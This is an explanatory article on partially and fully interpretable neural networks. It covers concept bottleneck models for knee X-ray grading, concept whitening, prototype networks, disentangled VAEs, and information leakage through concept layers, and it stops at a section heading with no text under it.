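# Partially and fully interpretable neural models

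## What does it mean for a model to be partially or fully interpretable?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs match known answers on a set of examples, and people then use the function on inputs whose answers they do not know. In a neural network, the function consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own weights, applies a simple non-linear step and outputs a new list. One prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretability, and no person can trace them all. A model whose calculation people cannot follow is called a black box.

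Researchers in interpretable machine learning build models that people can follow to varying degrees. A model is fully interpretable if a person can follow its whole calculation from input to output, and partially interpretable if they can follow only part of it, usually one layer in the middle of a network.

### An X-ray, ten findings and a grade

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe). They look for bone spurs, narrowed space between the bones, and sclerosis, a hardening of the bone next to the joint. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on 36,369 data points to assign these grades.

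The model has two parts, an encoder, g, and a head, f. The encoder is an 18-layer image network that turns the X-ray, x, into a list of ten numbers, c. Each number stands for a finding that radiologists record, such as narrowing of the joint space or bone spurs. The head is a small three-layer network that turns those numbers into the grade, y, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The ten numbers are the head's only input, so the X-ray can affect the grade only through them.

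One can cut any layered network in two like this. The list of numbers at the cut is an embedding, and in an ordinary network its coordinates have no names. Koh and colleagues trained their network on labels for both the ten findings and the grade, so that each coordinate corresponds to a concept, a property that a person can name. They call the result a concept bottleneck model. A radiologist can read the number for bone spurs to check whether the model detected one, and can change that number by hand to see whether the grade changes.

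A more demanding property is disentanglement: each coordinate carries one concept and no other. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write it as a constraint on a layer l and a chosen unit in it,

$$\text{Signal}(c, \text{unit}) = \text{Signal}(c, l),$$

which requires everything the layer holds about concept c to go through that one unit. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee. Rudin and colleagues reproduce an example from an image network in which a single unit responds strongly both to dining tables and to Greek-style buildings. In the knee model, a "bone spur" coordinate might respond to narrowed joints as well, since the two findings tend to worsen together.

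### The whole calculation or a part of it

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen for its field of use, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They call such a model fully interpretable when people can understand all of its calculations, as with a sparse linear model (a weighted sum of a few inputs) or a sparse decision tree. They contrast these with models whose calculations people can understand only in part, and with models whose individual predictions people can understand even though they can't understand the model itself. They prefer fully interpretable models for most problems with tabular data, but other researchers dispute this preference.

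A decision tree reaches its output through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. The clinical review *Osteoarthritis* lists what an X-ray must show for each Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and the list can be simplified into a small tree. The first test is whether the X-ray shows a definite bone spur. If it doesn't, the grade is 0 or 1, which Koh and colleagues merge into one level. If it does, the second test is whether the joint space has definitely narrowed. If it hasn't, the grade is 2. If it has, the third test is whether there are severe sclerosis and obvious deformity. The grade is 4 if both are present and 3 otherwise. Anyone who has the three answers can work out the grade by hand. The tree's faults are just as easy to find. For example, it gives a knee with a badly narrowed joint but no spur a grade of 0 or 1, at the healthy end of the scale.

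If an engineer replaces the three-layer head with this tree, a person can follow the step from findings to grade, but the encoder remains opaque. Rudin and colleagues use the same arthritis example to describe opacity in the other part of the network. Doctors and engineers may align a layer with medical concepts and still not know how the network combines those concepts into a diagnosis. A network with a readable embedding can therefore be opaque both before and after the embedding.

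Rudin and colleagues state the general problem of building an interpretable model in one formula, which in shorter symbols reads:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f, z_i) + C \cdot P(f) \right] \quad \text{such that } f \text{ meets } K.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidate models, the $z_i$ are the n training examples, and the loss L measures how wrong the model f is on each. The interpretability penalty P grows as the model gets harder to read, and the constant C sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to the loss. The interpretability constraint K is a condition that the model must meet, however much that increases the loss. For decision trees, the penalty is usually the number of leaves, the end points where the tree gives its answer. If the loss is the share of wrong answers and C is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it removes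 more than one error per hundred examples.

The formula also covers partial interpretability. Limiting the number of leaves in a decision tree restricts the whole function from input to output, whereas a disentanglement constraint restricts one layer and not the weights on either side of it. The formula does not determine which penalty to use. For tabular data, people usually want a model that uses few variables, but using only a few pixels would not make an image classifier interpretable. Rudin and colleagues concede that a solution to the problem may still not be readable enough to use.

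### How much counts as "fully"?

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a model transparent. Simulatability, the strictest, requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but no comparable guarantee is known for deep networks.

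Full interpretability in Rudin's sense is close to simulatability and decomposability together. A readable embedding makes a single layer decomposable but does not make any part of the model simulatable. Algorithmic transparency is separate from both, and a decision tree can be perfectly readable without it. The classic tree-growing algorithms choose one split at a time and never revise a bad one, so a user cannot tell how far the finished tree falls short of the best tree of that size.

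Size matters more than the type of model. A decision tree whose longest path has 20 tests can have 2²⁰ leaves, just over a million, but each prediction uses at most 20 tests. Lipton therefore distinguishes simulatability based on the size of the model from simulatability based on the computation needed for one prediction. The million-leaf tree is simulatable only in the second sense. If it were used for diagnosis, a patient could get a complete reason for one result, but no regulator could hold the whole model in mind and say what it does in general. Lipton concludes that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) take a similar view of deep trees and of linear regressions with hundreds of inputs, but add that one can often interpret parts of a model without understanding the whole. *Methods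 Overview* reserves the term "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse linear models, "if at all".

This makes "fully" a matter of degree. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) argues that a model becomes less interpretable as its number of inputs rises, perhaps with a threshold beyond which people can no longer grasp it well. Räz does not consider a linear model wholly opaque just because nobody can draw it, since the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere.

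*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) proposes a test to replace judging interpretability by eye. It treats the model as a graph of connected operations. The model passes if people can validly describe a set of pieces that together cover every node, and also every required combination of those pieces, up to the whole model. In a decision tree with a million leaves, each split is easy to describe, but the combinations are hard. Passing is sufficient for explainability but not necessary, so a model that fails may still be explainable. The scheme also measures how much of a model people have explained so far, which is useful because a model that could be explained completely may not have been explained yet.

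### Inputs that mean something

A person can sometimes carry out every step of a calculation and learn nothing from it. For example, one could train a small decision tree on the 50,176 grey values of a 224 by 224 pixel knee X-ray, and its first test might be whether pixel 30,412 is brighter than 117. Anyone could carry out this test, but the result has no medical meaning, and the same pixel would show different tissue if the patient's leg lay a centimetre further to the left. Rudin and colleagues therefore distinguish tabular data, in which each variable means something by itself (age, number of past strokes), from raw data such as images, sound and text, in which a single pixel, bit or word is of no use alone. Lipton's decomposability likewise requires individually interpretable inputs. *GFGE* (2026) defines the interpretability of data, separately from that of the model, as the degree to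 which an observer can assign meaning to the input features.

The three-question knee tree is fully interpretable if a radiologist looks at the film and writes down the findings, because the findings are the tree's inputs. If a neural network supplies the findings instead, the tree is only the head of a larger model, which is partially interpretable.

*Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026), a recent knee-grading system, has this structure. It uses neural networks to reduce an X-ray to 50 numbers: 22 about the joint space, 10 about bone spurs and 18 about sclerosis. Some have exact geometric definitions, such as the minimum joint-space width, which is the shortest of 16 distances between the thigh bone and the shin bone. A classifier that used only the 50 numbers reached an agreement score of 0.63 with the true grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The deployed version also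 uses 768 unlabelled numbers computed from the image, and it reached 0.84. Its score fell by 0.098 when the team set all 50 measurements to zero, and by 0.284 when they shuffled them. The measurements therefore influence the grade, but most of the score remains without them, so a doctor who reads only the 50 numbers misses much of what produced the grade.

The names of the coordinates also need checking. On test films, the network's spur grades for the outer side of the thigh bone agreed with the specialists' grades at only 0.10 on the same kind of scale, so someone who read that coordinate as "bone spur here" would often be wrong.

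### Other uses of the same words

In another line of research, a model is "partially interpretable" if people can follow every step from input to output for some inputs but not for others. In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) put a short list of rules in front of a neural network that classifies mammograms. If the film shows a round shape with a well-defined margin, the first rule returns "benign". If none of the three rules applies, the network classifies the case. The rules covered 63% of the test cases, so a patient can be given the complete reason for the classification in those cases but not in the other 37%. Frost and colleagues call a rule list "fully interpretable" if it classifies every case itself.

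"Deferring model" is a clearer name for this arrangement. The knee network with ten named coordinates is partially interpretable in the same way on every film, while the mammogram model is fully interpretable on some films and not at all on the rest. A model can combine the two. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) places a deferring tree after a concept layer. The paper describes the combination as fully interpretable on the inputs that the tree keeps, which is true from the concepts onward but not of the step from pixels to concepts.

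Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) split every prediction into a readable sum of contributions from single features and a black-box remainder for interactions between features. In *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) set a different standard for full interpretability. A system must be able to explain to one user why it made a decision, to another which concepts distinguish a class, and to a third what change in the input would reverse the result. None of the networks they reviewed could do all of this. A model could meet their standard without anyone being able to follow its calculation, so they and Rudin use "fully" to describe different properties.

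### Built in, or added after training

In both partially and fully interpretable models, the readable part is there by design. The alternative, post-hoc interpretation, is to train a black box and explain it afterwards. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic interpretability, which concerns the design of the model, from post-hoc interpretability, which concerns techniques for analysing an existing one. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) add in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that a network with built-in interpretability produces its explanation along with its prediction, while a post-hoc method needs a separate explainer. Models with built-in interpretability are also called "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" or "explainable-by-design".

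Koh and colleagues tried both approaches on the knee films. They trained an ordinary network to predict only the grade, then fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate the ten findings from the network's internal numbers. The probes' average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the concept bottleneck models, which were trained to predict the findings. A more elaborate probe might have done better, but it would then be harder to tell whether the network already represented the finding or the probe had computed it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes such results to standard training, which optimises prediction without tying any readable variable to the output, so post-hoc methods can succeed but are not guaranteed to.

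Other post-hoc methods approximate the black box with a simpler model, which can mislead people who rely on it. Frost and colleagues imagine an applicant who is told they were refused a loan because their salary was 15,000, while someone earning 10,000 gets one. However, Wickramanayake and colleagues note that post-hoc explanation needs no retraining and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, whereas building interpretability in may reduce accuracy and may require expert knowledge.

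The two approaches overlap. *Methods Overview* observes that multiplying each input of a linear regression by its weight, then subtracting the average of that product over the data, gives Shapley values, which people usually regard as a post-hoc method for black boxes. Partially interpretable models often need such methods for the parts that their design leaves opaque. Irfan and colleagues built their 50 knee measurements into the model, but the classifier that uses only those measurements is an ensemble of several hundred trees, far too large to read. They used SHAP, a technique for computing Shapley values, to find out which measurements mattered most. The top-ranked measurements were the left-right asymmetry of the joint space and the narrowing on the inner side of the knee.

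## How is an intermediate embedding made interpretable?

An engineer can make an intermediate embedding interpretable by constraining one layer during training and leaving the layers before and after it unconstrained. The constraint can use labels for each concept, example images, or only the statistics of the data.

### Training on labelled concepts

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. Each training example must include an input x, its concept values c and its answer y. A concept loss measures how far the encoder's output g(x) is from c, and a task loss measures how far the final prediction f(g(x)) is from y.

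There are three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the head learns to predict y from the true concepts. The head receives the encoder's predictions only once both are finished.
- **Sequential:** the encoder trains first, and the head then trains on the encoder's predictions. If the encoder often misses faint bone spurs, the head can learn to rely less on that coordinate.
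- **Joint:** both parts train together, by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

The constant λ sets the weight of the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

Koh and colleagues compared the three on the knee X-rays and on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as "black wings". The attribute labels were noisy, so the team gave all birds of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. The table gives the root-mean-square error for knees, on a grade from 0 to 3, and the share of wrong answers for birds.

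| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unconstrained, same layer sizes | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Unconstrained, no narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |

On the knee data, the constraint did not reduce accuracy and may have raised it slightly. On the bird data, joint training reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the other two methods reduced it by more than 6. The joint bird model used a λ of only 0.01, which left the encoder freer to adjust its version of the concepts to suit the task.

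Concept labels can improve accuracy because they give the network extra information. With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential model did as well as the unconstrained network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which every relationship is linear. Take k concepts and d inputs, and let r be the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the answers. They showed that for large datasets

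$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, standard model}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

With 10 concepts, 100 inputs and r = 0.1, the bound is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The bottleneck then has less than a fifth of the standard model's avoidable error. This advantage disappears if there are as many concepts as inputs.

Concepts can also make a model less dependent on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The unconstrained network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share attributes such as wing colour, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training and was less tied to any one of them. Koh and colleagues do not expect just any set of concepts to give the same protection.

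More recent results show a smaller gap on birds. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025), a bottleneck model trained jointly on only some of the available concepts classified 77.6% of the birds correctly, against 77.4% for an unconstrained network. The figures were 91.1% and 91.6% on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, and 73.8% and 72.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of everyday objects and animals. The best image networks have exceeded 99% on CIFAR-10 for years, so these results show the effect of the constraint on a modest network.

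The comparison makes the bottleneck look better than it is, because its training doesn't prevent a coordinate from encoding more than its concept. Almudévar and colleagues added a penalty on this extra information. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 73.5% on birds, 88.7% on animals and 70.5% on CIFAR-10, which is 1.6 to 3.9 points below the unconstrained network.

### Replacing a concept by hand

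In an intervention, a person corrects a misread finding and the head recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by looking up the true values for the test films. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of those true values came from a single radiologist, so a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but the team did not test this with people.

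The training method affects how well interventions work. The independent model did slightly worse than the other two before any correction, but it had the lowest knee error once all ten findings were corrected, because its head had trained on true values. A joint knee model with λ set to 0.01 made slightly worse predictions when given the true concepts. Its coordinates no longer matched the findings they were named after, so the head could not properly use a correct value.

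In the sequential and joint bird models, the head receives an unbounded score for each yes-or-no attribute, and no particular score corresponds to "yes". To intervene, Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Feeding the head probabilities instead made interventions on the joint model more effective, but raised its error without interventions from 19.9% to 22.4%.

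Replacing the knee model's three-layer head with a single linear layer also made interventions less effective, even though accuracy before intervention was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. A linear layer is the easiest head to read, so this result is awkward for anyone who wants both the head and the concepts to be readable.

An intervention changes a number in the model, so its effect on the prediction doesn't show what would happen if the patient's condition changed. Suppose swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling value can still make the predicted grade more accurate, but reducing the patient's swelling would not treat the arthritis.

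Interventions, like explanations, are only meaningful if the encoder predicts the concepts well. The Knee-xRAI system's spur grades are weak, but better ones are possible. Irfan and colleagues cite an earlier network, by Tiulpin and Saarakkala, whose spur grades reached agreement scores of 0.79 to 0.94, depending on the part of the joint.

### Concept whitening

A coordinate can predict its concept accurately and still correlate with the coordinates for other concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, address this with a module that changes the geometry of the layer. It replaces a normalisation layer, a standard component that rescales each unit's output.

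The module starts by whitening the embedding. It subtracts the average embedding μ and multiplies the result by a matrix W, chosen so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embedding, this requires WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Many matrices satisfy the condition, because whitened data stay white when rotated. The module uses this freedom to choose a rotation Q, with axes q₁, q₂ and so on, that lines up the first k axes with k concepts:

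$$\max_{q_1,\dots,q_k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^{T}\, W\big(z(x) - \mu\big) \quad \text{such that } Q^T Q = I.$$

Here z(x) is the embedding of image x, and X_j is a set of n_j images that show concept j. Q is chosen so that images of airplanes, for example, score as high as possible on average along the airplane axis, while all axes stay at right angles. Training alternates between teaching the network its main task with Q fixed and, after every 20 batches of images, adjusting Q with everything else fixed.

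The concept images can come from a different dataset, so the main one doesn't need concept labels. Chen, Bei and Rudin trained networks to recognise scenes in the Places365 dataset and took their concepts from objects cropped out of MS COCO, a collection of annotated photographs. They inserted the module into four pretrained networks and trained each one for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points, for example from 54.5% to 53.9% in an 18-layer network.

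The average similarity between embeddings of images from different concepts was about 0.74 in the ordinary network and 0.05 with whitening, on a scale where 0 means at right angles and 1 means the same direction. It was also about 0.74 in a network with an extra loss for classifying the concepts, which supports the argument that predicting concepts does not by itself separate them.

An axis can still fail to represent the concept it is named after. With the module in the second layer, the images that scored highest on the airplane axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. A layer that early in the network could not represent an airplane, so the axis represented the nearest available combination of colours. With the module in the 16th layer, the highest-scoring images did show airplanes.

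Most of the layer's axes are unnamed. The formula assigns meanings to k axes, and Chen, Bei and Rudin trained three or seven concepts at a time. The remaining axes must be uncorrelated with the named ones but can otherwise represent anything, and the head uses them too. Rudin and colleagues point out that naming all of a layer's 500 units would take a long time because it would require loading example images for 500 concepts. Some concepts also usually occur together, such as airplanes and sky, so forcing their coordinates to be uncorrelated may distort both. Chen, Bei and Rudin suggest keeping groups of related concepts uncorrelated with each other while allowing correlation within each group.

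### Comparing image patches with stored ones

Some properties are easier to show with examples than to name. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with prototypes, which are stored parts of training photographs. It needs only species labels for training.

A convolutional network, the usual type for images, reduces a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of numbers that describes one region. The model also stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, each a list of the same length. For each prototype p, it finds the closest cell z and converts the distance into a similarity score:

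$$s_p = \max_{z} \log \frac{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The score is near zero when no cell resembles the prototype and grows as the best match gets closer. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype showing that species' head and 1.447 against one showing a Brewer's sparrow's head, which correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.3. The 2,000 scores form an embedding in which each coordinate is identified by a picture instead of a name. The classification head multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

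Training has three stages. First, the encoder and the prototypes train together, with extra loss terms that draw each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and away from those of other species. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, which justifies showing that patch as a picture of the prototype. Finally, the head trains alone, with a penalty that shrinks the weights between a prototype and other species, so the model relies mostly on evidence like "this looks like a woodpecker's head" rather than "this does not look like a sparrow".

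On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below to 2.9 points above that of the corresponding ordinary network, depending on the encoder. Adding the outputs of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of comparisons to read.

Ji and colleagues class prototype networks separately from concept-based ones because they explain a decision by comparison with a representative case. According to a review of the field, *This looks like what?* (2025), researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable because its final layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The last condition is the hardest to guarantee. The encoder that determines which patches are close to a prototype is a black box, and a picture of a wing does not show whether the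 match was in colour, shape or texture. Chen, Li and colleagues found and removed some prototypes that matched background. Rudin and colleagues warn that in medical images a prototype could match text printed on the film.

### Disentangling without labels

In materials science, for example, the relevant concepts may be unknown, so nobody can label them or pick out examples. Researchers then try to infer the underlying factors from the data alone. A common tool is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder maps an image x to a mean and a spread for each coordinate of an embedding z. A second network, the decoder, is trained to reconstruct x from a z drawn at random from this distribution.

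The β-VAE, a variant meant to produce disentangled embeddings, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction because it is high when the decoder p(x|z) gives the original image a high probability. The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's output q(z|x) is from a fixed distribution p(z), usually independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. It penalizes encoding information about the image. If a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, it carries no information and its penalty is zero. If for some image it has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, the penalty is ½(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 3.8 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The constant β multiplies this penalty. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. With β = 4, the penalty for that coordinate is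 about 15 nats, so using it is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

*FAVAE* (2019) explains why this should separate factors. Averaged over the data, the KL term splits into three parts: the information that z carries about x, the dependence among the coordinates (their total correlation), and the distance of each coordinate from its normal distribution. Penalising total correlation favours independent coordinates. But β also multiplies the first part, so the network discards information it needs. According to *ControlVAE* (2020), a large β gives good disentanglement but poor reconstruction.

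Some later variants try to avoid that drawback by putting the extra penalty only on total correlation. Others replace the KL term with |KL − C| and raise the allowance C during training, so that the network can learn factors one after another. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) tracked this in a simplified model that generated shapes from known factors. The model began to use size when C reached 7.3 nats, the type of shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines these penalties in a single objective. The β-VAE is the special case with C = 0 and no separate penalty on total correlation.

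### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no such objective can guarantee success. Suppose that two independent normal factors determine every image: an object's size, z₁, and its brightness, z₂. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

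The two variables in u are also independent and normal with variance 1, but each mixes size with brightness. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images from u, with the same frequencies, as the original decoder produces from z. Someone who has only the images cannot tell which pair of variables is the "real" one, however many images they have.

The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one mappings f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but each coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor almost everywhere. An embedding that is disentangled with respect to z is therefore entangled with respect to f(z), and z and f(z) fit the data equally well. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that disentanglement may still be possible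 in practice, because real data have structure that a method can exploit, but the method then needs suitable assumptions about both the model and the data.

Locatello and colleagues tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random starting points per strength. The starting point and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method. The team found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. For most methods, a stronger penalty made the randomly drawn coordinates less correlated but made their means, which people normally use as the embedding, more correlated. The team also found no evidence that disentangled embeddings reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks.

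Later work on identifiability, the question of when data determine the factors, has shown what extra information is enough. In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues proved that a VAE can recover the factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each, if every input comes with a second observation such as a time or a class label. The factors must be independent given that observation, and their distribution must vary enough with it. In the same year, Locatello and colleagues showed that pairs of images that differ in only some factors can also be enough, even if nobody says which factors changed. These results reduce the need for labels without contradicting the theorem, but a person must still look at each coordinate and decide what to call it.

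Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that unsupervised methods worked on faces and single objects but not on scenes such as whole rooms, perhaps because objects such as beds and lamps tend to occur together and so are not independent factors.

### What happens when a concept is missing

Even perfectly disentangled concepts may not be enough for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the requirement as

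$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0.$$

The left-hand side is the information that the input X provides about the answer Y once the concepts C are known. If it is zero, the concepts are complete, and also using the image would not improve the prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. Suppose there are 100 photographs: 50 of mammals, 30 of lizards and 20 of salamanders. The model has two concepts, "fur" and "four legs", and detects both without error. The mammals all have both, while the lizards and salamanders all have four legs but no fur. The head therefore receives the same two values for every lizard and salamander, and must give them all the same answer. Its best choice is "lizard", which is right for 30 of the 50. Including the mammals, the model classifies 80 of the 100 photographs correctly.

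In general, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\sum_c P(c)\, \max_y P(y \mid c) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8.$$

A larger head or more training data cannot raise the accuracy limit. If the photograph always shows which animal it is, the information about the label that the concepts miss, I(Y;X|C), is 0.5 × 0.97, or about 0.49 bits per photograph. Adding the concept "scales" reduces this to zero and raises the limit to 100%.

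The limit applies only if the coordinates carry no information beyond the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues trained models to identify the shape of an object in the MPI3D dataset, using concept labels that were poor predictors of shape. With the strongest penalty on extra information, accuracy was 24.9%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model with the same labels reached 99.9%, so its coordinates must have carried other information, an effect researchers call leakage.

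### Side channels

Designers who know that their concepts are incomplete can add an explicit side channel for the information they miss. The side channel supplies unlabelled coordinates r(x) alongside the concepts c, so the prediction becomes f(c, r(x)). The deployed Knee-xRAI system, for example, uses 768 unlabelled numbers in this way.

Espinosa Zarlenga measured the benefit of extra coordinates on the bird photographs, using only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck model classified 47.6% of the photographs correctly. A model with 500 extra coordinates reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well as the bottleneck model did.

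The side channel may also carry the concepts, a drawback Koh and colleagues had already noted in 2020. If a radiologist sets "bone spur" to zero, the spur may still influence the grade through an unlabelled coordinate. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, the model with 500 extra coordinates hardly responded to interventions when trained in the usual way. The remedy was to add an extra loss term, the task loss computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. With a heavy weight on this term, the head learned to use the supplied concepts, and accuracy rose as more of them were corrected.

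Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete, so an accurate model that is partly explained is preferable to an inaccurate one that still can't explain everything. Almudévar and colleagues object to surplus information inside the concept coordinates and suggest a separate coordinate for what the concepts miss. A reader then knows which coordinates have no names, but still has to measure how much they contributed to a given prediction.

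### Concept lists from language models

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of photographs is expensive, and somebody must first decide which attributes to label. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly automated both steps. They ask a language model for the visible features of each class, such as "a long tail" or "whiskers", and remove duplicates and unsuitable phrases. A vision-language model then replaces the human labeller by scoring how well each phrase matches a picture. Oikarinen and colleagues obtained 143 attributes for CIFAR-10 this way using GPT-3, and Almudévar and colleagues used 64 of them in the experiments described above.

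A longer list of concepts can still be incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built on generated concepts still tend to perform worse than unconstrained networks in their developers' own tests, which implies that the images contain useful information the lists leave out. The method also works only for concepts that people can put into words and that the vision-language model can recognise. A language model can suggest "sclerosis" for a knee X-ray, but if the vision-language model has seen few X-rays, the coordinate named "sclerosis" may measure something else in the picture.

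## What can stay hidden when only the embedding is interpretable?

In a concept bottleneck model for knee X-rays, the reader sees ten numbers with medical names. The encoder may have computed a number from the wrong part of the X-ray. The number may also carry information beyond what its name describes, which the head then uses. Both problems can occur even when the model predicts every concept accurately.

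### The right concept from the wrong evidence

The concept loss compares the encoder's number with a label, regardless of which pixels the encoder used. If bone spurs and narrowed joints usually occur together in the training data, an encoder can predict "bone spur" from the narrowing and still have a low loss. It will then be wrong about the patients for whom separate readings matter most, such as those with a spur and a normal joint space.

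Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for this problem in the bird models. They used saliency maps, which shade each pixel of a photograph by how strongly it affects a chosen output. For the concept "wing pattern", the maps covered the entire bird in both a jointly and an independently trained model. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg. Both models had predicted these concepts correctly on the photographs used.

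The bird labels make such shortcuts easy because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes. An encoder that recognises a species by its head can therefore predict the leg colour without using the legs, and its prediction would count as correct even for a photograph in which a branch hides them.

Saliency maps are weak evidence, however. They are a post-hoc method, and Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing versions may be ill-suited to concept models. A diffuse map may reflect the method rather than the encoder. A more direct test would be to edit the legs out of a photograph and check whether the number changes.

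### One finding that predicts too well

The same team found stronger evidence of a different problem. They trained knee models with only one of the ten findings in the concept layer, repeating this for each finding. For comparison, they gave a head only the true value of that finding, a setup they called the concept oracle. If a coordinate carries only the finding, the model should not do much better than the oracle.

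The jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, well below the oracle's 0.59 to 0.80. The gap was largest for the tenth finding, where the joint model's error was 0.44 and the oracle's was 0.80. Adding the other nine findings reduced the joint model's error only to 0.42, whereas the oracle's error fell to 0.16 once it had all ten true values. The joint model's single coordinate must therefore have carried most of what the encoder could extract about the grade, even though it was labeled as one finding.

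Sequentially trained models, whose encoders were trained without the grade, also matched or beat the oracle on all ten findings, though by at most 0.09. This is probably because the encoder outputs fractions. If a finding has the levels 0, 1 and 2, a prediction of 1.4 reflects uncertainty between levels 1 and 2, and the amount of uncertainty may depend on how damaged the rest of the joint looks. Margeloiu and colleagues treat differences of this size as minor, and conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

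### Two kinds of leakage

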